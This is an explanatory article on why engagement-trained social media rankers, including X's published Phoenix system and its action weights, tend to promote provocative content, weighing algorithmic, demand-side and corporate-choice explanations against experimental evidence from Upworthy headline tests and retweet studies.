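# Why feeds trained on engagement favour provocative content, and whether anyone programmed them to

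## How a feed learns from clicks

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform assembles each time a user opens the app. Early feeds were mostly chronological, with the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. The large platforms now use a ranker, a learned system that scores each available item by predicting how the user would respond to it, and they show the highest-scoring items first. The ranker predicts recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time, which the industry calls engagement.

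People often complain that these feeds favour provocative content, meaning content that tends to arouse anger, indignation, moral outrage or hostility to another group. One popular explanation is that nobody planned this, and that a system trained to increase engagement, given no information about people, learned to provoke them because it works. On this account, a viewer of cute animals gets more cute animals, while a viewer of politics gets angrier politics. Whether this is right depends partly on how people behave and partly on how the system works, because what the system learns and what engineers build in affect different parts of the pipeline.

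### Thousands of candidates, one list

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its ranking code. Twitter released a first version in March 2023. X released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and expanded it in May and August.

The documentation that accompanies X's code (X, 2026) describes what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed. The system fetches the user's recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts. It takes recent posts by followed accounts from a store in memory and finds posts by strangers by searching the whole platform. This search already depends on learning. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same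 length. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It then retrieves the posts with the largest sums.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted. The rest go to the ranker, which X calls Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released openly. For each post, Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mute its author, report it, and so on. X's May documentation lists fifteen such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code made with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions. A further step combines the predictions into one score per post and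 sorts the posts by score. By the same reading's count, a few thousand candidates enter, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 are there to replace posts that a final round of checks removes.

Facebook's feed works similarly. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes how the system gathers all the posts a user could see, reads thousands of signals about each, and predicts which ones the user will find most interesting. A server cannot record interest, so likes, shares and comments serve as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one really wanted.

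### The score

The combining step is a single line of arithmetic:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum covers all the actions the ranker predicts. The probabilities come from the model and vary by user and post. The weights are numbers in a settings file and, apart from some special cases, are the same for everybody.

Suppose two posts compete for one place in a user's feed, with invented probabilities. The model gives the first, a photo of a cat, a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a reply. It gives the second, a political insult, a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, the cat photo scores 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 and the insult scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so the cat photo goes first. If a like instead has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, the cat photo scores 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175 and the insult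 scores 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425, so the insult goes first.

| Weights | Cat photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.105 | 0.07 |
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.1175 | 0.425 |
| Like 0.5, reply 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.075 | 0.17 |

The cat leads by 0.06 on likes and the insult leads by 0.025 on replies, so the insult ranks higher when a reply counts for more than 0.06 ÷ 0.025 = 2.4 likes. The model's predictions are the same in all three rows of the table, and only the settings file changes.

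The ratio in the second row comes from the code Twitter published in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a line-by-line reading of that code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so one reply counts as much as 27 likes. (*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates a reply with 27 retweets, but the correct figure would be 13.5 if a like is worth half a retweet, as the same analysis states.) These weights belong to the second set that Twitter made public. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, users found that a like outweighed a retweet in the first set, and the engineering team replaced those numbers, explaining that they dated from Jack Dorsey's time as head of the company.

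The formula has one term for replies. A reply that thanks the author adds as much as one that curses the author, because the server records both as replies. The formula also ranks the same posts differently for different users. Suppose a second user scrolls past politics and almost never replies to it, so the model predicts a 0.01 chance that this person will like the insult and a 0.002 chance that they will reply. Under the August 2026 weights, the insult then scores 0.015, far below the cat, and appears near the bottom of this user's feed, even though the same code and weights put it at the top of the first user's.

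### The weights X published

The January 2026 release showed the system's structure but not the parameters that weight the different signals, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that it remained unclear how the system evaluates content. The August release included those parameters, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

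X's algorithm gives a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying a post's link to share it 20. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, and Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, give the same figures. The table that Foreground Digital, a marketing agency, copied from the code also lists weights for negative actions: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for marking a post "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author, and −234 for a report.

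*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that the current viewer will take an action, not the number of earlier viewers who took it. People were therefore mistaken to conclude, from weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, each weight also reflects how often people take the action. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and would barely affect a score without a large weight.

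Given that comment, a reply weight ten times the like weight does not show that X values a reply ten times as much. If replies are ten times rarer than likes across the network, the two terms contribute equally to the score of an average post. The large weight lifts posts that draw unusually many replies for the number of likes they get. In the example, the insult gets 0.15 from replies and 0.02 from likes, while most of the cat's score comes from likes.

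Small weights can also be misleading. Each second a user is predicted to spend looking at a post adds only 0.004, but ten seconds would add 0.04, close to the 0.05 that the cat photo gets from its likes. This calculation uses only the coefficients, and the result would change if the system rescales the predictions internally.

Negative actions can also put the cat back ahead of the insult. With the August weights, the insult leads by 0.095. The score subtracts 43.2 times the predicted probability that a viewer will mark the post "not interested". The cat therefore regains the lead if the model predicts that probability to be 0.22 percentage points higher for the insult than for the cat, or roughly one extra viewer in 450. For reports, a difference of about one viewer in 2,500 is enough. So the published weights alone don't determine whether X's ranker puts insults above cats. The ranking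 also depends on how often users who see an insult reply to it and how often they ask to see less of it.

X keeps changing the weights. Mick reports on each new version of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which in early December 2026 listed a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. The weights for mutes, blocks and reports were the same as in August. The "not interested" weight had earlier moved to −47.52 and then to −52.272, each time by exactly ten per cent, which looks like deliberate tuning. X has also written a rule to stop counting predicted replies on posts that fish for them, though Mick could not confirm that the rule is live.

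### Two ways of learning

Supervised prediction is learning from examples whose answers are already known. Here, each example is a line in a log recording a user, their history, a post they saw and whether they replied. The model outputs the probability of a reply, and the training procedure compares it with what happened. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of lines. Suppose that 1,000 showings of similar posts to similar users led to 30 replies. Predicting 0.03 for each showing gives a total penalty of about 135, compared with 148 for predicting 0.01 and 171 for predicting 0.10. The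 penalty is lowest when the prediction matches the real frequency. This training improves accuracy without favouring replies, so correctly predicting that a post will get no reply is as good as correctly predicting a quarrel. The system favours engagement afterwards, when it multiplies the predictions by the weights and sorts the posts.

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, such as showing a video, receives a number called the reward, such as the minutes watched, and adjusts its parameters so that choices that led to high reward become more frequent. Nobody supplies the right answer for each case, so the system has to try different actions and compare the results. Its objective, the quantity that training increases, is usually a total over time: the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the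 designers pick. If γ is 0, only the response to the next item counts. When γ is close to 1, later responses count almost as much, so the system may increase its total by showing something that brings little reward now but changes what the user responds to later.

X's documented ranker scores a post by adding up only the predicted responses to that post, which Phoenix computes without regard to the other posts in the batch. The code also includes a small element of trial and error. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place in the feed, to give it a chance of a response. An optional mode, off by default, picks that post with a bandit algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning that balances options known to do well against options it has hardly tried.

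Such exploration exists because the platform trains each new version of the ranker on a log of users' responses, and that log only covers posts the previous version selected. A post that was never shown has no likes or replies, so the log doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed it.

Showing insults more often gets them more replies, but this alone doesn't make the feed show them even more. The model estimates replies per showing, and extra showings make that estimate more precise. The estimate rises only if people become more likely to answer insults, or if the insults become better at drawing answers. Either could happen, but something outside the formula has to cause it.

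A feed also adapts faster than retraining would allow. Phoenix takes the user's recent actions as input at each request, so an evening spent replying to political posts changes its predictions that same evening, without any change to the model's parameters. The main delay comes from caching. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X can reuse scored posts for up to three minutes, so a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed.

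### What people write, what the model learns, what users supply

X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is an input to a model, and a hand-engineered feature is one that a person thought up, such as a score for the author's reputation or a count of the viewer's friends who liked the post. Engineers designed many of these for older systems. Phoenix instead takes the sequence of a user's past actions and learns which patterns in it help predict the next one. People at X still decide a lot besides these inputs.

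They decide which actions the model predicts and which of them count. In August, for example, a visit to the author's profile had a weight of zero. They also set the weights and the corrections applied after the sum. Posts by strangers keep 75 per cent of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent, and later posts keep progressively less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. For original posts by someone whom the user follows and who follows back, a reply has a weight of 20 instead of 5. Other people write the visibility rules, which can bar a post regardless of its score. At least one of these rules affects the example of the cat and the insult. In Mick's reading of the code, a post that X has labelled as an insult aimed at people never reaches the For You feed of anyone who doesn't follow the author, whatever the reply weight.

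None of the fifteen actions in X's documentation is a topic or an emotion. If the ranker treats indignant political posts differently from calm ones when it forecasts replies, that difference lies in Phoenix's parameters, which were learned in training and not written by an engineer. Those parameters are also the part of the system that outsiders can inspect least. *What's missing*, an inventory of the August release, lists the live model's trained parameters among the things X withheld, along with the prompts for the AI system that labels posts and the method for building a user's action history. In May, X did include a small pre-trained version of Phoenix, with two layers, so that people could run the pipeline. Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity. That doubt is fair for the learned part, but outsiders can read the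 weights and filters, at least if the public code matches what X runs.

The parameters in turn depend on what people did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data, because the data contain the patterns of user behaviour. If users stopped replying to insults, the predicted probability of a reply would fall at the next retraining, with no change to the code. If an engineer instead lowered the reply weight to twice that of a like, the cat photo would rank first immediately, but the model would still predict just as many replies to the insult.

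A ranker can promote only what somebody has written, and people who want an audience pay attention to what it promotes. X published its weights on 13 August 2026. Two days later, Foreground Digital told readers to "make posts people forward" and to avoid anything that might get them muted. Hutchinson's summary for social media managers followed on 17 August. Advice like this changes the posts available to the ranker, so a new weight affects the feed immediately, by reordering existing posts, and again some weeks later, by changing what people post.

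## Three explanations for provocative feeds

There are three explanations for why provocative posts reach the top of a feed. Zeynep Tufekci, Guillaume Chaslot and Yuval Noah Harari blame the system's training objective, which is to find whatever draws a response. Kevin Munger, Joseph Phillips and Nick Clegg point to what users want to watch and post, and to their responses to provocation. Frances Haugen points to managers' decisions to set the ranking weights as they did and leave them in place. All three factors are present in every ranked feed, so the disagreement is about what would have to change for the provocation to stop.

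### The objective is enough

While writing about Donald Trump's rallies in 2016, the sociologist Tufekci replayed some of them on YouTube and noticed that the site had begun to recommend increasingly extreme videos. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) ruled out "a cabal of YouTube engineers" and based her explanation on the business model. Google, which owns YouTube, sells attention to advertisers and earns more the longer people stay. She wrote that the algorithm "seems to have concluded" that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with, or to incendiary content in general.

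In her 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, Tufekci had already explained how this could happen without malice. With machine learning, she said, "we're not programming anymore, we're growing intelligence that we don't truly understand". The same methods work for selling shoes and for selling politics, and they don't distinguish between the two.

By 2019 she was making the claim more strongly. *YouTube's algorithm hacked a human vulnerability, setting a dangerous precedent* (Birmingham, 2019) reports that she told a technology conference that YouTube's developers had used machine learning to increase watch time. She said the system "had discovered a human vulnerability", which was that people find slightly edgier things more attractive. By her account, no engineer had stopped to ask whether they should be doing this. She was more careful in print. In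 2018 she admitted that good data were hard to come by, and in *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, an April 2019 column in Scientific American, she wrote only that the algorithms appeared to have figured out that wild claims, hate speech and outrage are especially engaging.

Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011, and one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*, Chaslot (2019) called the consequences "unintended" but "not unpredictable". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of a talk he gave in late 2019 describes the loop. Divisive videos held viewers longer, so the system promoted them, and creators who saw such videos doing well made more of them. He compared this to a self-driving car that shows its passenger advertisements. If the car's objective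 is advertising time, it will end up taking long routes and sitting in traffic jams, even though nobody asked it to.

Chaslot knew only an early system from the inside. Tufekci recounts that Google dismissed him in 2013, over his performance according to the company, and for pushing too hard for changes according to him. Google Brain, the company's AI division, took over the recommendations in 2015, and he could study that later system only from outside, using a program that clicked through its suggestions.

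In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the argument to YouTube and Facebook. According to Picciano's notes on the book, YouTube wanted to raise viewing from 100 million hours a day to a billion, and its algorithms learned that "outrage drives engagement". Harari adds that moderation tends not to, in a line quoted in Tasmanian Times' *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari*. His Facebook case is Myanmar, where an abbot who had refused to hand Muslims over to a mob was competing for attention with preachers of hatred. In a passage reproduced in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari calls the algorithms "the kingmakers". He writes that they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories". To produce that result, a ranking algorithm only has to predict that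 the sermon will get a weaker response. Harari's argument still holds if "decided" is read this way rather than as a literal preference for the conspiracy theory.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, agrees about the outcome. In his *Banquet speech* (2024), he said that AI had created divisive echo chambers "by offering people content that makes them indignant". In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said that people write the program that tells a network how to learn, but the finished system takes its structure from data and is "not something that anybody programmed". He was speaking of neural networks in general, and his description fits a ranker's learned parameters but not the weights that people set.

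Put in order, the argument from clicks to provocation runs as follows:

1. The platform orders its feed so as to increase engagement.
2. Many users engage more with provocative content than with the neutral content that competes with it.
3. The system's data contain some signal that separates the two kinds, though nobody needs to have labelled either as provocative.
4. A system that learns from enough responses will find such a difference and show more of whatever gets the higher response.
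5. No filter, penalty or other term in the score cancels the advantage.
6. Therefore the feed will contain more provocative content than a feed ordered without regard to engagement, and nobody needs to have intended this.

The second premise is a claim about people, and the companies have disagreed about it. According to The Next Web (2019), Mark Zuckerberg had admitted that borderline content, roughly material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules, was more engaging. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's own studies showed people engaged more with quality content. Chaslot was inclined to believe Zuckerberg. The fifth premise can also fail. Under the weights X published, a slightly higher chance that viewers will mark an insult "not interested" is enough to move it back below a cat post in the ranking.

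### A learner that knows only two labels

The fourth premise doesn't require a sophisticated system. Take a program that stores four numbers: the showings and clicks for items labelled A, and the showings and clicks for items labelled B. It has no information about what the labels mean. A is neutral content, which users click in 4 per cent of showings, and B is provocative content, which they click in 6 per cent.

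The program begins by showing both labels equally often. After 100 showings of each it can expect 4 clicks on A and 6 on B, but luck easily reverses numbers that small, and roughly one such program in four would have A ahead. Statisticians measure this kind of luck with the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured quantity. For the difference between the two click rates, after n showings of each label, it is

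√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ n] = √(0.0948 ÷ n)

The true difference of 0.02 equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.01, which happens at n = 0.0948 ÷ 0.0001 = 948. After about 950 showings of each label, with roughly 57 clicks on one and 38 on the other, the program will rank the two labels correctly about 98 times in 100. One person who sees a hundred items a day would take 19 days to supply that many responses. A platform that pools responses from millions of people gets them almost at once.

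From then on, the program shows the label with the higher click rate 90 per cent of the time and picks at random the other 10 per cent, in case the rates change. Half of the random picks are also B, so B fills 90 + 5 = 95 per cent of the feed. That is nineteen times A's share, although B's click rate was only one and a half times A's. Clicks rise from 5 per cent of showings to 5.9 per cent.

The size of the preference hardly affects how often the program eventually shows B. If users clicked on B 4.1 per cent of the time instead of 6, the program would need about 311,000 showings of each label to separate the rates by two standard errors, but it would then show B as often as it would at 6 per cent. A real ranker compares individual posts, and some neutral posts rank above some provocative ones, so the result is less lopsided. Still, a small average difference in response can produce a large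 difference in what people see.

| What the program favours | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | B's share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label with more clicks | 4% | 6% | 95% |
| The label with more clicks | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Neither, it always picks at random | 4% | 6% | 50% |
| The label with fewer clicks | 4% | 6% | 5% |

The first two rows use the same code with different users. The last two rows keep the users' behaviour from the first row but give the program a different objective or none. The feed fills with B only when the objective favours clicks and users click more on provocation. Tufekci and Harari are right that this requires no rule about provocation, but a person did write the rule that favours clicks.

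A single average also hides differences between people. Suppose that 30 per cent of users follow politics closely and click on 13 per cent of the B items they see, while the other 70 per cent click on only 3 per cent. Everybody clicks on 4 per cent of A items. The average for B is still 6 per cent (0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 3), so a program with one tally for all users shows everybody mostly B, even though most prefer A. If the program keeps a separate tally for each group, it shows B 95 per cent of the time to the political users and 5 per cent of the time to the others. B's overall share falls to 32 per cent, and the overall click rate rises from 5.9 to about 6.5 per cent. In this example, personalisation gives the platform more clicks with less provocative content overall, and most of that content goes to the users who are more likely to click on it. This is a simple version, with assumed click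 rates, of the popular story about cute animals and angry politics.

Modelling Tufekci's claim that YouTube keeps showing people more extreme videos requires different labels. Let B mean "one step more extreme than the last video this person watched" and A mean "about as extreme as the last one". If people click more on B, the same program will choose B 95 per cent of the time, and the videos will keep getting more extreme for as long as people prefer the next step. Tufekci compares YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food, and says the diners' tastes adjust to it. That adds a claim that the users themselves change. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further, arguing that such systems learn to change people to make them easier to predict. Neither happens in the two-label program, which fills feeds with provocation even though its users' click rates are fixed.

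### The feed reflects demand

The managers of Tufekci's restaurant tell the health inspectors that they are just serving what people want. Three years later, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, made a fuller version of this argument. In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*, Clegg (2021) objected to the picture of people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will", which he found in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* and in Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism. He granted that the systems were opaque, that companies should be frank about how they work, and that users needed more control. But according to City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*, he denied that Facebook was responsible for increased polarisation and said that people should "make their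 peace" with algorithms.

Clegg still held this position in September 2025, when he argued at Intelligence Squared that the charges against social media algorithms were overblown. Carrigan (2025), in *Hostility to the techno-determinism as intellectual alibi for political and social harms*, describes an interview in which Clegg called it "patronising" to credit platforms with a significant influence, because "people have agency". Carrigan objects that Clegg argues against a claim few critics make, that feeds hijack people's minds, and then treats every claim about the power of platforms as refuted. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* criticises Clegg's assumption that users choose freely and rationally.

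Carrigan's objection holds in the two-label example. Users are free to ignore every provocative item, and they do so in 94 out of 100 showings, but the program still fills the feed with provocation because it responds to the other six. So people can have all the agency Clegg credits them with and still get a feed that most of them would not have put together. Clegg's better point is that the feed changes when people click on something else, as in the second row of the table.

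Munger and Phillips, political scientists then at Pennsylvania State University with no company to defend, make a more detailed case. An early draft of their paper, which Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes in a reply, mockingly called the rival view the "Zombie Bite" theory. On that theory, people are at risk because an algorithm designed to maximise watch time "has learned to show people far-right videos". In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) argue that the audience for such videos may have already existed but lacked media that matched its views.

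The supply-side explanation starts with cost. An hour of television takes a large team, whereas one person with a laptop camera can sometimes make an hour of political video in an hour. Fans pay creators directly, through monthly donations or paid messages that the creator reads out during a live stream, so a small, devoted audience can support a channel that advertisers avoid. The psychologist Jordan Peterson was receiving more than $33,000 a month through his donation page before he closed it. Creators also stage debates with one another, as in the popular series "Internet bloodsports". These debates are cheap to produce and hold attention better than a monologue.

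On the demand side, Munger and Phillips list reasons people might have wanted this material before YouTube offered it: lost jobs, isolation, distrust of mainstream media, and long hours when they could listen but not read. In their account, the recommendation system helps unknown creators find viewers and saves viewers the trouble of searching, so it matches people with videos that suit them and doesn't need to convert anyone.

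Munger and Phillips base their explanation on a description of 35 right-wing channels with about 26,000 videos. They sorted the channels into Conservatives, an "Alt-Lite" that enjoys offending progressives, and an openly white nationalist "Alt-Right". Viewing of all three groups rose between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017, viewing of the Alt-Lite and the Alt-Right fell steeply, even though both were uploading more videos, while viewing of the Conservatives held steady or grew. YouTube began its effort to demote far-right videos in January 2019, about a year and a half after the decline began. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had settled for far-right channels because those were the closest available match to their own opinions, and left when mainstream conservatives arrived.

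Munger and Phillips present this as a hypothesis that fits the trends, and it does fit them better than the idea that the system steadily pulls moderate viewers towards the extremes. The trends are weaker evidence about the ranker's role. The view counts are running totals collected in May 2020, so older videos had longer to accumulate views, although this applies to the Conservatives too, and their numbers did not drop. YouTube may also have changed its ranking before 2019 in ways outsiders couldn't see, and Munger and Phillips concede that they can never be sure how much of a video's audience comes from interest and how much from the algorithm. Far-right content is also not the same as provocative content, since some of the Conservative channels that kept their audiences, such as Steven Crowder's, often break taboos for laughs.

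In his later work, Munger gives more weight to what creators learn about their audiences. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* (Wojcicki was YouTube's chief executive), he calls the usual story about the recommendation system "incomplete, and potentially misleading". In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) identifies audience measurement technology as the key mechanism. YouTube gives every creator a running count of views and likes, which lets a creator do what the two-label program does. She posts a calm video and an angry one, sees that the angry one got 50% more views, and makes more angry ones. This could happen even with a purely chronological feed. In Chaslot's loop, creators copy what the ranker has already promoted, whereas in Munger's account they can arrive at provocative content without a ranker.

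The remedy depends on who makes the videos. Munger reasons in *Social Data Research Fellowship* that if extreme videos come mostly from committed ideologues, a platform has to demote or ban those people. If the videos come from people making them for money, it is enough to stop paying for that kind of video.

### Companies chose it

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, was lead product manager on its civic misinformation team and later worked on counter-espionage, and gave internal documents to Congress. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she rejected the demand explanation, saying the problem was "not simply a matter of some social media users being angry or unstable", but the result of "deliberate choices".

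Frances Haugen agrees with Tufekci about the mechanism. At her Senate hearing on 5 October 2021, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she said that content which provokes an extreme reaction is more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare, and that Facebook knew this. She didn't think Facebook had ever "set out to make a destructive platform", but she faulted managers for what they did once they could see the effects.

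One explanation starts with the company's objective. When a senator called Zuckerberg the "algorithm designer-in-chief", Haugen answered that he had built a company so driven by measurement that "The metrics make the decision", and added, "Unfortunately, that itself is a decision". She said Facebook's growth staff constantly tried small changes to the product to make it grow. This resembles the two-label program, with versions of the product in place of labels on posts. If staff keep whichever version gets more engagement, they can arrive at settings that favour provocation without anyone having proposed it. Haugen's point was that somebody had decided to run the company this way and had the power to stop. She noted that Zuckerberg held more than 55 per cent of the voting shares.

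The next explanation concerns what the companies knew. Haugen testified that Facebook's staff had tested whether Instagram's recommendations can lead a young user to content promoting anorexia, and had confirmed that they can. This example isn't about political anger, but it shows a company testing where its own system leads. She also said that Facebook had run experiments on people who post, and that it ranks some posts highly partly to attract likes and comments, because people who receive them post more. At YouTube, Chaslot noticed that divisive recommendations went along with rising watch time and told his team, but nobody had much incentive to act because they feared losing watch time, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his talk. When managers learn of an effect that nobody foresaw and keep the objective anyway, the effect becomes closer to a policy.

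Haugen's best example of a choice is Facebook's handling of the 2020 election. Facebook changed its settings before the vote to make the platform less "reactive and twitchy", restored the old ones afterwards, and brought the safeguards back on 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the US Capitol. If she is right, people at the company could change how posts spread, with the same users and trained models, whenever they thought it urgent enough. Facebook said it lifted the safeguards because they affected free speech, while Haugen thinks the company wanted its growth back. Her account of its motives is an inference. When a senator suggested that the company's reason for breaking up her old team was an excuse, she replied, "I cannot see into the hearts of other men".

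She also described a less deliberate process, in which the staff responsible for growth worked separately from the staff who dealt with harm, and new growth projects regularly undid safety measures that the other teams had fought for. If so, much of what she calls choice would depend on whose projects won inside the company. That is harder to blame on one person, but it still depends on how managers organised the teams.

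Haugen told the Senate that platforms have "100 percent control over their algorithms", as quoted in Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing*. She was arguing for a change to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what users post, so that people could sue over ranking decisions. The 100 percent figure looks too high given Hinton's remark that nobody programs a trained network, but engineers still control the weights and filters, which is enough for her argument. Two months later, in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told the House of Representatives that Facebook "programs its algorithms to maximize profits" and "is running the show". Tufekci reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's motives. She said in her TED talk that what matters is the structures and business models that people in technology build.

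### What each explanation predicts

Since all three explanations allow for provocative feeds, finding one doesn't help to choose between them. They differ over the following:

- If the objective is enough, a feed ranked for engagement will contain more provocation than a chronological feed from the same accounts, even at a company where nobody knew that provocation worked. With the same users and the same posts, ranking for something other than engagement should reduce it.
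- If the feed reflects demand, people who find videos through searches and subscriptions will end up with about as much provocation as people who follow recommendations. Audiences will move when new channels appear, with no change to the ranker. Munger's fellowship project proposes a narrower test, whether viewers' comments on a channel's earlier videos predict what its later videos contain.
- If companies chose it, platforms with similar users and similar technology will differ according to what their managers tolerate, and provocation will rise or fall when managers change the settings. Internal records should also show that staff measured the effect and offered a remedy, and that managers turned it down because it would have cost engagement.

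## Which content draws more engagement, and why

All three explanations depend on provocative posts getting a stronger response than the posts around them. Whether they do depends on the type of response. Moral language is associated with more retweets but fewer clicks. On Facebook, negative news gets fewer comments than other news, while posts about the opposing party get more.

Clicks are the easiest form of engagement to test fairly, because a news site can show randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and compare the clicks. Shares on Facebook and Twitter are harder to compare. People can share a post only if they have seen it, and a ranking algorithm helps decide who sees it, so a high number of shares may partly reflect earlier ranking.

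### Clicks

Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012 and known for its clickbait, ran thousands of headline tests. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of them from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines, 205 million showings and about 2.8 million clicks. They used word lists to count positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful", and negative ones, such as "wrong" and "awful".

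In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative to the average click rate, 1.39 per cent of showings, so a negative word added about one click per 3,100 showings. No editor would notice that by eye, but a learning system could detect it with enough showings. By the same calculation as for the two-label program, about 1.1 million showings of each kind of headline would separate the two click rates by two standard errors.

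Negative wording and provocation are different, though. Robertson and colleagues found that sad words in headlines raised clicks, joyful and fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. Moral words also lowered clicks, and negative words raised clicks less in headlines that contained moral words too. An exploratory analysis did link outrage, which they treated as a blend of simpler emotions, to more clicks. In one test, about a cannabis story, visitors clicked on 0.79 per cent of showings of a headline containing the words "Make Both Sides Angry". The rates for two other versions were 0.60 and 0.58 per cent, and the rate for a headline with a joke about the numbers 4 and 20 was 0.94 per cent.

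Hostility towards a group has a larger effect. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) used 43,932 of Upworthy's headlines to separate the effect of negative wording from that of wording about group identities. Negative wording alone raised clicks by 4.3 per cent, identity wording alone by 5.9 per cent, and the two together by 9.9 per cent, which is close to their sum. Negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, but negativity about in-groups raised them by only 1.6 per cent. This is the best evidence that provocation, as distinct from bad news, causes people to click. At a starting click rate of 1.39 per cent, a learning system would need about 30,000 showings of each kind of headline to detect a 14.1 per cent advantage, instead of 1.1 million.

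Matias (2024), who had published the archive of Upworthy's tests with Kevin Munger and Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, reported that 22 per cent of the tests may not have assigned visitors to headlines at random. His best guess is that between June 2013 and January 2014 a cache, a server that keeps copies of pages, showed everybody the same headline until the copy expired. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

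A bigger worry is that Upworthy's readers may not be typical. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint covering more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, reports no average effect of negative wording on engagement, but large differences between platforms. In accompanying experiments with 8,369 people, the effect depended on what readers wanted. Those looking for credible information took negative wording as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and engaged less. For those looking for enjoyment, the same wording could make a story more appealing. So the 2.3 per cent figure probably describes Upworthy's readers better than people in general. A ranker trained on another site's readers might learn that negative headlines have no effect on engagement, or that they reduce it.

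### Shares and retweets

The best-known finding on sharing is that tweets with more words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", tend to get more retweets. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They classed a word as moral-emotional if it was on both their list of moral words and their list of emotional words. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19 per cent more retweets for gun control, 17 per cent for same-sex marriage and 24 per cent for climate change. Words that were only moral made no clear difference on the first two topics and were associated with 4 per cent more retweets for climate change.

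Moral-emotional words can be positive as well as hostile. Most of the tweets about same-sex marriage were favourable, and many people used the hashtag #lovewins. Each positive moral-emotional word in those tweets was associated with 92 per cent more retweets, and each negative one with 13 per cent fewer. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets than positive ones. People seem to have shared the moral emotions that matched the mood of each debate.

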